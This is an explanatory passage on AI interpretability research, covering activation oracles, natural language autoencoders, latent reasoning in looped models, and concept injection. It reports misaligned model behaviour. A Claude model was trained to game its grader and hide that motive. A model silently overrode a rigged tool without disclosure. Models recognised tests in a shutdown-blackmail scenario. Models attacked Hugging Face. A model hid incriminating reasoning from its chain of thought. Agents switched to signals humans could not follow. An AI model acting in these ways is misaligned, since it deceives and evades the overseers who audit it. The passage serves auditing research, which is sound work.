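The separation also has an advantage, because the Taboo models learned never to write their secret words, while the oracle had no such training and could name them. However, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that an oracle can acquire a similar gap in its own training. They trained oracles on activations from Qwen3-8B models that were each hiding one of five words, expecting the oracles to become specialists. On models trained only to play the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word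 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

A linear probe could still find the missing word in the oracle's own activations. Removing the oracle's added weights from some of its middle layers partly restored the answer. When a target was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but not "moon". A word in the background of every training example doesn't help to tell one answer from another, so the oracle presumably learned to disregard it. The result comes from one small model and five words, but it suggests a risk in trying to improve an oracle by training it on the model to be audited.

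An oracle's answer can therefore be accurate and grounded in the target's activations without being a self-report. When the oracle names "moon", the operator learns that the target's activations carry information about the word, but not whether the target could report this itself if it were willing to. To find that out, the operator has to ask the target or train it to explain itself.

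## Descriptions that can be turned back into activations

Training a natural language autoencoder doesn't require questions with known answers, as training an Activation Oracle does, because each description is tested against the activation itself. One model, the verbalizer, describes the activation in words. A second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone, and training rewards both models when the result is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the method to three of Anthropic's Claude models and released autoencoders for several open models. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method.

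### How the two models learn

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, which stays frozen. The verbalizer's prompt contains an activation from a middle-to-late layer of the target and a request for four or five snippets of text describing it, rather than a specific question. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

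Let h be the original activation, scaled to length 1, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation. Training minimizes

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. To report the result on a scale that is easier to read, the researchers use the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the reconstructor gets this down to 0.15 (both numbers are invented). The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

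The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from its starting point.

L does not require the description to be readable. An unprepared verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore added a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarized what it guessed a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8.

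The descriptions also became more informative during training, although some of the gains were small. When another model classified a text from the description alone, its accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### Steering by editing a description

The reconstructor also lets an operator change the model's activations by editing a description. The reconstructor turns the original and edited descriptions into activations, and the operator adds the difference to the model's activations.

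Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this while Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already included "rabbit", the word with which the model went on to end the couplet. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. If z′ is the edited description, they computed

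Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They then scaled Δ to length 1 and injected it at the line break like any other concept vector. Errors that the two rebuilt activations share cancel out in the subtraction, so neither has to be very accurate.

With a strong enough push, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

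The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector may simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the operator's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took descriptions of a token at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and added the resulting vector at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's choice, and the result did not appear to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

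Both experiments show that the reconstructor can turn an edit into a vector that changes behavior in the intended way. They are weaker evidence that the verbalizer's original description was true. A person who had read the prompt could write "even numbers are rewarded", change one word, and perhaps get an equally effective vector. Comparing that vector with the one from the verbalizer's edited description would show how much the verbalizer had contributed.

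### A rigged calculation tool

In a test before the release of Opus 4.6, a user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 while reading the question and relied on this answer instead of the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

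They then traced the computation with the same kind of method that revealed the two routes for adding 36 and 59. Components for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a component for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. This is good evidence that the model had precomputed its answer. The references to deception are harder to check, because no known component represents an intention to deceive the way one represents a final digit.

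### Signs that a model suspects a test

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves as it would with real users. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In one run, the model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

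To measure how common this is, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model grade the description of each. If any description indicated awareness of being tested, they counted the transcript as aware. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a rate of 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate for conversations with real users was below 1%. Of the 16 evaluations in the full study, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

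Nobody can observe what the model believed, so there is no ground truth for these rates. To check them, the researchers made changes that should make the model more or less suspicious that it was being tested. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. They also made a vector from the difference between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a similar prompt without the announcement. Adding this vector to the model's activations raised the rate in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.

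The verbalizer may have inferred from signs in the activation that the prompt was a test, even if the target never drew that conclusion. The rate would still fall with realistic prompts, because they contain fewer such signs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think such an inference is less likely for a verbalizer that receives a single activation than for a model that can reread the whole conversation. The vector may also add the topic of testing without adding a belief that the model is being tested. In a control set of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic's staff, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But subtracting the vector also made the model write about its suspicions less often in three evaluations, which suggests that the vector affects something the model uses.

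The rates are also not probabilities, because they depend on the number of descriptions per transcript. Suppose the method wrongly flags one description in 1,000, and its errors are independent. It will then flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

of transcripts by mistake. It can also miss real cases. On the blackmail test, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely came from that passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates only to compare tests or conditions.

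### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that an autoencoder's description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, you can direct a friend to "the man with the martini" even if his glass contains water. Good reconstruction requires only that the description pick out the activation.

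An autoencoder for Qwen3-8B turned activations into descriptions in words, then rebuilt the activations from those descriptions. The rebuilt activation was closer to its original than to any of 999 others 95.7% of the time. But when the text was about Alice giving apples to Bob, one description was about Sarah giving away marbles.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each claim against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its theme, 28% of claims about a named person or thing, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were at least related to the text.

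*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results for open models. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic released, between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The descriptions were still informative, since a model that saw only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Unsupported claims also aren't always false, because a claim may correctly predict what comes next in the text.

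The two groups disagree about how training affects confabulation. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects became more common as the FVE rose.

### Can the reconstructor detect false claims?

If the reconstructor relied only on true claims, an auditor could test each claim by deleting it and seeing whether the reconstruction got worse. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to judge any single claim. They have more confidence in claims that recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens, because those claims were more often true.

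Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced claims with false alternatives instead of deleting them. Of 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when replaced. The true share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing the descriptions left the reconstruction largely intact, but masking their content words ruined it, so the reconstruction seems to depend mainly on the general subject of the text. An adversary could therefore add a false detail to a description without lowering its reconstruction score much.

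The opposite problem is a private code, in which the reconstruction depends on a false claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or word order. But an invented name is still the same name in French, so these tests can't rule out a code in which false details carry information.

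Dingeto found such codes in small autoencoders trained on template stories, where the true content of each activation was known exactly. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on some false statements. Dingeto then gave the descriptions to a second reconstructor that had never been trained on that verbalizer's output. Its reconstructions still depended on the true statements, but not on most of the false ones. The false statements had apparently acquired a meaning specific to the original pair, somewhat as "lack" affected Gemma in a way its English meaning doesn't fully explain.

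### Starting from false descriptions

A replication on Qwen2.5-7B tested how much the content of the warm start matters. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Claude's ordinary summaries and another on summaries in which Claude tried to make every statement false. A judge model then scored the claims in 1,000 new descriptions from each, giving partial credit, so the percentages are average scores.

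| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder thus reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Reinforcement learning made the first autoencoder's claims less truthful.

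This may be partly because Claude didn't manage to make everything false. Its false summaries almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the last word matters a lot to the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the text, reached an FVE of 0.67. False details may also follow a pattern. If texts about one subject tend to produce the same kind of mistake, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the mistake.

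Training did remove statements that carried no information. In another run, the researchers ended every summary with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. A false statement that varies with the text can survive because it helps the reconstructor.

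These experiments used one small, older model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more true claims despite an FVE of only 0.61, so the problem may be less severe in larger models. This result also means that an operator can't use the FVE to tell which of two autoencoders makes more true claims.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

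When a model answers a mathematics problem immediately, any reasoning must happen in its activations, so descriptions of those activations could in principle show the steps. Researchers tested this on about 900 school competition problems, using the released autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They read the description at the last token before the answer.

The results were mostly negative. Gemma solved 45 of the 123 easiest problems. The description included the correct answer for 84% of those 45, but often among several other numbers, and it clearly favored the correct one for only 42%. It contained a recognizable line of reasoning for 16% of the problems Gemma solved, and for just one of the 78 Gemma got wrong.

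In one of the most impressive examples, the question was how many diagonals an octagon has, and the description contained the formula n(n − 3)/2 and the answer, 20. But the verbalizer might have recovered the question from the activation and supplied the formula itself. To test how well guesswork could do, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. The reconstructor did about as well with the best of ten invented descriptions as with the real one.

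They also varied the price in a problem about cans of soup and tried to reconstruct the activation for each version. In all three models, the reconstructions were less accurate than the average activation across the versions, so the FVE for this set was below zero. An autoencoder can still have an FVE of 0.7 on ordinary text because most of the variance there comes from large differences, such as that between a recipe and a court report. It can capture these while missing the difference between 24 and 25 cents. Gemma's autoencoder picked up some of the effect of the price, but Qwen's picked up almost none.

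A description can also omit a number that the model has computed. In a separate test on arithmetic problems with two-digit answers, a linear probe on Qwen3-8B's activations identified the first digit every time. The descriptions contained that digit about half the time and never clearly gave the whole answer.

### Changing the training

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can overlook true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be any of four vectors: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that truthfully conveys "horizontal" rules out two of them. But the remaining two average to (0, 0), so the reconstructor has no better guess than before. In general, the lowest average squared error it can achieve with a guess of length 1 is

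2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. Here μ is zero and the error is 2, with or without the word "horizontal". The verbalizer therefore gets no reward for including it.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor choose (1, 0), so the description earns a reward. On three open models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness, and unsupported claims increased less than under the standard method. The reward still doesn't check claims against the text, so a false claim can earn it.

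Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead. His method, RECAP, adds simple predictors during the target's own training. Each one reads an activation and has to predict a chosen fact about the text, such as whether it contains a particular word. The target minimizes

language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss

where w sets how much the predictors count. This pushes the target to keep the chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. In Pythia-160M, a very small open model, doing this for 64 words had no clear cost in language-modeling ability. When a newly trained verbalizer stated that a word was present, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary copy of the model.

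A probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. It ranked true claims above false ones about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe on the ordinary copy. Dingeto then had an adversary insert lies into the descriptions, choosing lies that harmed the reconstruction least. The first probe still ranked true claims above the lies 95% of the time, while the probe on the ordinary copy did no better than chance.

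RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance, and adding it to a model requires further training. It also shows what information an activation stores, but not whether the model uses that information. Altering the activations at the layer in question barely changed the small model's behavior.

### Describing the difference between two models

An operator may care more about what fine-tuning has changed in an activation than about everything the activation contains. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) therefore gave verbalizers the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's, as Karvonen and colleagues had done with their oracles.

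They first used word analogies to test whether a verbalizer can interpret sums and differences of activations. For example, taking the activation for "Paris", subtracting "France" and adding "Italy" should give something like "Rome". In four open models, 80 to 87% of the descriptions contained the target word, and almost none contained the subtracted one. Associating Italy with Rome does not fully explain this, because in analogies where the added word alone never produced the target, the combination still did so in 77 to 82% of descriptions.

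They then tested the verbalizers on the Taboo models, each of which hides a secret word. With only neutral prompts, the verbalizers recovered the word for most of them. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to write anything. Some successes were accidental, since the verbalizers produced "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret. Further training on six Taboo models, with a bonus for naming the word, improved results on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while wrong secret words remained rare. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10%.

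The method did less well on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An AI agent that used the descriptions to work out what the training was about scored 2.67 out of 5. It scored 3.18 with an Activation Oracle, 3.55 with an existing method for comparing activations, and 1.80 when it could only question the models. The descriptions tended to open with a genre label such as "Blog-style article", and the agent often mistook the label for the main finding.

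An autoencoder for the original model usually worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining. It failed on a coding model with extensive further training, and its FVE fell considerably on Llama's Taboo models.

### The case for a tool that suggests hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for recurring themes, use them to form hypotheses, and test those by other means rather than asking anyone to take the descriptions at face value. For this purpose, a high rate of false details is tolerable if checking them takes little effort and the descriptions sometimes point to something nobody would have thought to look for.

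An early version of Opus 4.6, for example, sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The user had mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. They began to suspect faulty training data, and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples confirmed the hypothesis whether or not each description was accurate. The researchers could have asked an Activation Oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, but only if they already suspected it, and the question itself might have prompted a yes.

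A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this motive. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor without access to the training data discovered the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts when it had an autoencoder, and in less than 3% when it had only other tools, including ones for examining activations. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it may have drawn on what it learned in that training as well as on the activations. An auditor can still use its descriptions as leads, but they are weaker evidence of what the target was representing at that moment.

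The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so it is impractical for operators searching for such leads to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Some hypotheses also can't be checked independently. An engineer can search the training data for mistranslated examples, but there is no comparable record of whether Opus 4.6 believed that the blackmail scenario was a test.

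## Models that reason or exchange messages in vectors instead of words

A language model that answers a mathematics problem immediately must do all its reasoning in one pass through its layers. Most current models reason for longer by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and reading them back. Latent reasoning replaces some or all of this writing with vectors that the model feeds back into itself, so an operator who wants to follow the steps has to interpret activations.

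### From written steps to latent steps

When a model processes a new token, its tenth layer can use what the ninth layer computed for earlier tokens, but its first layer can't use anything the last layer computed. In an ordinary model, a result from the last layer gets back to the first only if the model writes it down as a token. Latent reasoning removes this restriction. If h(t) is the final-layer activation at step t, the two kinds of step are

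written: input(t + 1) = embedding of the token chosen from h(t)

latent: input(t + 1) = h(t)

Since an activation can hold far more information than a single token, a latent step can pass on more than a written one.

Coconut, from 2024, applies the latent rule for several steps before the model answers. CODI, from 2025, trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning and then the answer. The student has to reach the same answer through latent steps, and training moves its activations closer to the teacher's at the point where it answers.

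Six latent steps improved arithmetic accuracy about as much as written reasoning did in a CODI model that researchers built from Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. On grade-school word problems, the model got 36.7% right when it answered directly, 42.1% with written reasoning and 41.6% with latent steps. On another set of arithmetic problems, it got 67.8% right when it answered directly, 80.4% with written reasoning and 83.3% with latent steps. Neither kind of reasoning helped with commonsense questions. The model used the same weights in all three modes, so the gains came from the extra steps, not from different training.

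### Running the same layers again

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, send each token's vector through the same layers more than once before producing any output. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a pair of open models from ByteDance and several universities. The larger has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times, so each token goes through 192 layers' worth of computation.

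The two Ouro models match ordinary models about three times their size on most benchmarks. Looping made them better at combining facts, but it didn't help them store more, since looped and ordinary models both held about 2 bits per parameter.

Ouro can also learn when to stop. After pass t, a small component outputs a probability λₜ of stopping there, given that the model hasn't stopped already. The probability of having stopped by pass n is

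1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

and the model stops when this reaches a threshold. With λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5 (invented numbers), the total is 0.2 after one pass and 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after the second pass. In practice, the released code seems to run all four passes and then choose among them, according to *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, a technical overview from September 2026.

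A looped model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation before each token. The same overview describes a hybrid from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which writes every token but also blends the previous token's final activation into its next input. These activations form a second channel that nobody can read as text, even though the written chain of thought looks complete.

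### What "neuralese" means

The word "neuralese" first described numeric messages that cooperating AI agents had invented to talk to each other, according to Langtree's *Neuralese Recurrence* (2026). It now usually refers to a model's reasoning in vectors. In the full version, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains it, a model sends the vector from its last layer back to its first, with no text in between.

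Without the text, people lose a record they can read, search and edit, and that a cheaper model can monitor for signs of misbehavior. After OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators worked out what had happened largely by reading the models' chains of thought, as the policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026) in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*.

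But a chain of thought is not a full record of the model's computation, and it may not be faithful. Langtree mentions models that learned to write meaningless rows of dots and still solved multi-step problems, though on tasks constructed for the purpose. The more a model can compute between tokens, the less it needs to write down, so looping matters for oversight even when the model still writes a chain of thought.

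### What is known about current models

Anyone can download Ouro or Nanbeige4.2-3B and confirm that it loops, but whether OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6 Astra does is disputed. Shortly before Astra's release in September 2026, *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that it uses recurrent depth.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Depth here means the number of steps that must happen one after another before the model writes a token. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) points out that he didn't deny that Astra loops. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The technical overview notes that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement, but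 considers looping highly likely. By October, Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treated the looping as fact.

The effect on oversight is better documented than the architecture. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and is better at controlling what it writes there. In an independent test that Understanding AI cites, Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

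None of this shows that looping is responsible. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, blames three other developments: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning. Looping should also make a model smarter without written reasoning, however, so his last explanation is compatible with looping being part of the cause. Several safety experts worry less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

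So Astra probably loops to a limited extent, and it certainly still writes a chain of thought. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it replaces the chain with vectors, as Coconut does.

### Decoding six latent steps

The researchers who built the CODI model from Llama 3.2 1B also tried to read its latent steps. One of their problems describes a team of 3 that recruits 5 new members, after which each member recruits 2 more people. The written solution would be

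3 + 5 = 8

8 × 2 = 16

8 + 16 = 24

The logit lens, which reads an activation as if it came from the final layer, gave 8 for the third latent vector and 16 for the fifth. The pattern held across 1,000 problems made from 20 templates. The final answer, 24, didn't appear, probably because the training solutions left out the last line. The intermediate numbers were prominent even when the model answered incorrectly, so finding a number in a vector doesn't show that the model used it properly.

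They therefore replaced one latent vector at a time. Accuracy fell when the third or fifth vector came from problems with a different intermediate number, but didn't change when it came from other problems with the same number. So the number itself mattered, not just whether the vector suited that particular problem. Replacing the fifth vector also changed some answers to the value that the new number implied. This happened far more often than with a random vector, although most answers stayed the same.

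This may be because the model can work out part of the solution directly from the question. To prevent that, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging activations over many versions of it. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on the unaltered problems. Vectors from unrelated problems worked as well as the originals, as long as they held the same intermediate numbers.

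These are about the easiest conditions for reading latent reasoning. The model is small, every problem has exactly two intermediate numbers, and the model learned to reason in words at the same time as in vectors. A model that learned latent reasoning only from rewards for correct answers might reason in steps that don't match any a person would write.

### Removing a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested Coconut and CODI versions of three models by setting one of the six latent vectors to zero and counting how often the answer changed. On grade-school word problems, it changed in roughly 10 to 20% of cases for several models, and more often for some. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed in less than 10% of cases. Zeroing a middle vector often had the largest effect, and stronger models were less sensitive.

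A low figure doesn't prove that a step does nothing, since the model may recover the same information from the question or another step, and a high figure doesn't show what the step contains, because a vector of zeros is unlike anything the model normally receives and may simply disrupt it. The CODI replacements are more informative about a step's contents because each one inserts another plausible vector and comes with a prediction of the new answer.

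The researchers also measured how a change at step t affects later steps. They had the model answer early, at step s, and compared the probabilities it gave the correct answer's tokens with and without the change:

influence of t on s = average of KL(p ‖ p̃)

Here p and p̃ are the two sets of probabilities, and KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much they differ, equaling 0 when they are identical. In written reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next, but in latent reasoning the influence often skipped steps. In Coconut, it often went straight from an early step to the last. A step-by-step description of latent reasoning could therefore be right about what the steps contained but wrong about how the model used them.

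### The claim that looped models are more faithful

Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's reasoning is more faithful than a written chain of thought. Ouro is trained to predict the next token after every pass, so an operator can read a provisional answer each time. They report that these provisional answers agree with the final output better than written reasoning does, and they take this to indicate that the answers cause the output rather than being justifications made up afterwards.

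That evidence is observational. The provisional answers could agree with the final one because the model settled the question in the first pass and later passes changed little. Each pass starts from the vector the previous one left, so the vector is bound to affect the outcome, but the word an operator reads from it might not capture the part the next pass uses. Testing this would require the same kind of replacement as in CODI. The operator would swap the provisional answer in the vector for another and check whether the final output changes to match.

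### Sending activations to another model

Models can also pass vectors to each other. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, describe a demonstration in which two voice agents spoke English until each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to modem-like sounds that no human listener could follow. Human speech carries about 39 bits per second, and two machines don't need to keep to that rate. Xie and Alanwar think language belongs in a model's input and output, not in its internal representation, but accept that dropping it internally makes the model harder to audit.

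One model usually can't use another's vectors directly, so a method called Cache-to-Cache trains a translator between two models' key-value caches, which store the information about earlier tokens that attention uses. LatentMAS avoids training but requires models with compatible structures.

*Share the Symbol, Not the Vector* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SYNC, a method that avoids both requirements by sending numbers that identify words rather than sending vectors. Both models share a numbered list of 221 English words. A sender that reads "A is red and sweet" transmits the numbers for "red" and "sweet", both assigned to object A. The receiver has its own vector for each word, which is the average difference between its activations for that word and for "unknown" in twelve standard contexts. The receiver's prompt reserves places for facts about A, and the program injects the vectors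 for the sender's chosen words there.

To succeed on a test scene, the receiver had to answer four questions correctly. Two were about a pair of objects, for example the color and the taste of two candies. The other two were the same questions after the candies had swapped colors but kept their tastes. The table shows the success rates for four receivers when Google's Gemma 4 was the sender.

| Receiver | Vectors added at an early layer | Vectors added at middle layers | Message as text |
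|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.3% | 77.8% | 98.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 96.9% | 0.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3% | 4.5% | 97.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 76.0% | 6.3% | 87.8% |

The vectors never did much better than text here, and sometimes did clearly worse. SYNC shows that one model can pass facts to another without text or a trained translator, but not that this improves the answers. The message consists of numbers that stand for words, so an auditor can look them up, which wouldn't be possible with raw activations.

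### Presence and content

Even when a message from another model improves the answers, the receiver may not be using the information in it. The extra vectors might help by giving the receiver more positions to compute with, or just by disturbing it in a useful way. A scrambled message of the same size separates these effects:

total gain = (scrambled − no message) + (true − scrambled)

The first term is the gain from the presence of a message, and the second is the gain from its content. In SYNC, the researchers scrambled messages by pairing each word with another word's vector, while keeping the size of the change to the activations the same. Success fell to 4.4% or less for every receiver. Without a message, success is zero by design, because the receiver gets no information about the swap and so can't give different answers before and after it. For Qwen3.5-27B, at least 93.9 of the 98.3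 percentage points gained therefore came from the message's content. On an ordinary benchmark, where a model can score well without a message, a message's presence could account for much more of the gain.

The layer matters because later tokens read the facts from the lower layers' caches, which a vector added halfway up doesn't change. The researchers first tried to predict which layers were usable by asking a receiver to repeat the word they had added. GLM-4-9B could do this almost perfectly at every depth they tried, including depths where it couldn't use the word to answer questions. So a model may be able to name what someone has put into its activations without being able to use it in the rest of its computation.

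### Translating a message by the beliefs it produces

Agents that invent their own messages share no vocabulary with humans, so researchers have to decide what counts as a correct translation. In 2017, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein proposed matching each message to the human phrase that would give a listener the same beliefs about the situation.

In an invented example, one agent has to guide another to one of three cars. A certain message would make a listener 90% sure that the sender means the red car. The phrase "the red one" would make the listener 92% sure, while "the one on the left" would leave the red and blue cars equally likely. "The red one" is the better translation because it would leave the listener with nearly the same belief as the original message.

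This standard applies to any vector that another system receives, even one that doesn't resemble a word. Like the plug-in evaluation of neologisms, it compares effects, but it looks at what a listener would conclude rather than what a model would write. It has a similar weakness, because if the red car was always on the left during training, both phrases produce the same beliefs and nothing in the data shows which one the message corresponds to. The translation also covers only what a listener can learn about the cars from the message, not how the sender came to choose it.

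### Asking for a summary

A developer could ask a model that reasons in vectors to write a summary of its reasoning afterwards, but the model might write the summary without using the vectors. The CODI model, for example, learned to write out solutions as well as to reason in vectors. If it answered 24 and then explained that 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24, it could have worked out these steps from the question a second time.

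The replacement experiment suggests a way to test whether the summary is grounded. An operator could replace the fifth latent vector, which holds 16, with one that holds 18, and keep the trials in which the answer changes to 8 + 18 = 26. The operator would then ask the model for the summary without showing it the answer, so that it can't work backwards from 26. If the summary still gives 16, it didn't come from the step that produced the answer. If it gives 18, it depends on that step and is grounded in this respect. The operator would have to repeat the test for other steps and other kinds of problem, because a model that can report an intermediate number may not be able to report why it multiplied.

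## Testing whether a model notices a concept placed in its activations

A model that writes "I notice a pull towards the ocean" may be describing its activations, or it may be imitating the way people describe their minds. Asking it more questions can't settle which, because it can answer those by imitation too. In concept injection, the researcher places a known concept in the model's activations and checks the model's report against it. The prompt stays the same, so if answers differ systematically with and without the injection, the difference must come from the activations.

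Lindsey used this method on nine Claude models in a study that first appeared in October 2025. Most later work copies his design or disputes what it shows.

### The question and the scoring

Lindsey made vectors for 50 random words by essentially the method that Zou and colleagues later used for "ocean". He told the model in the prompt that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on only some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

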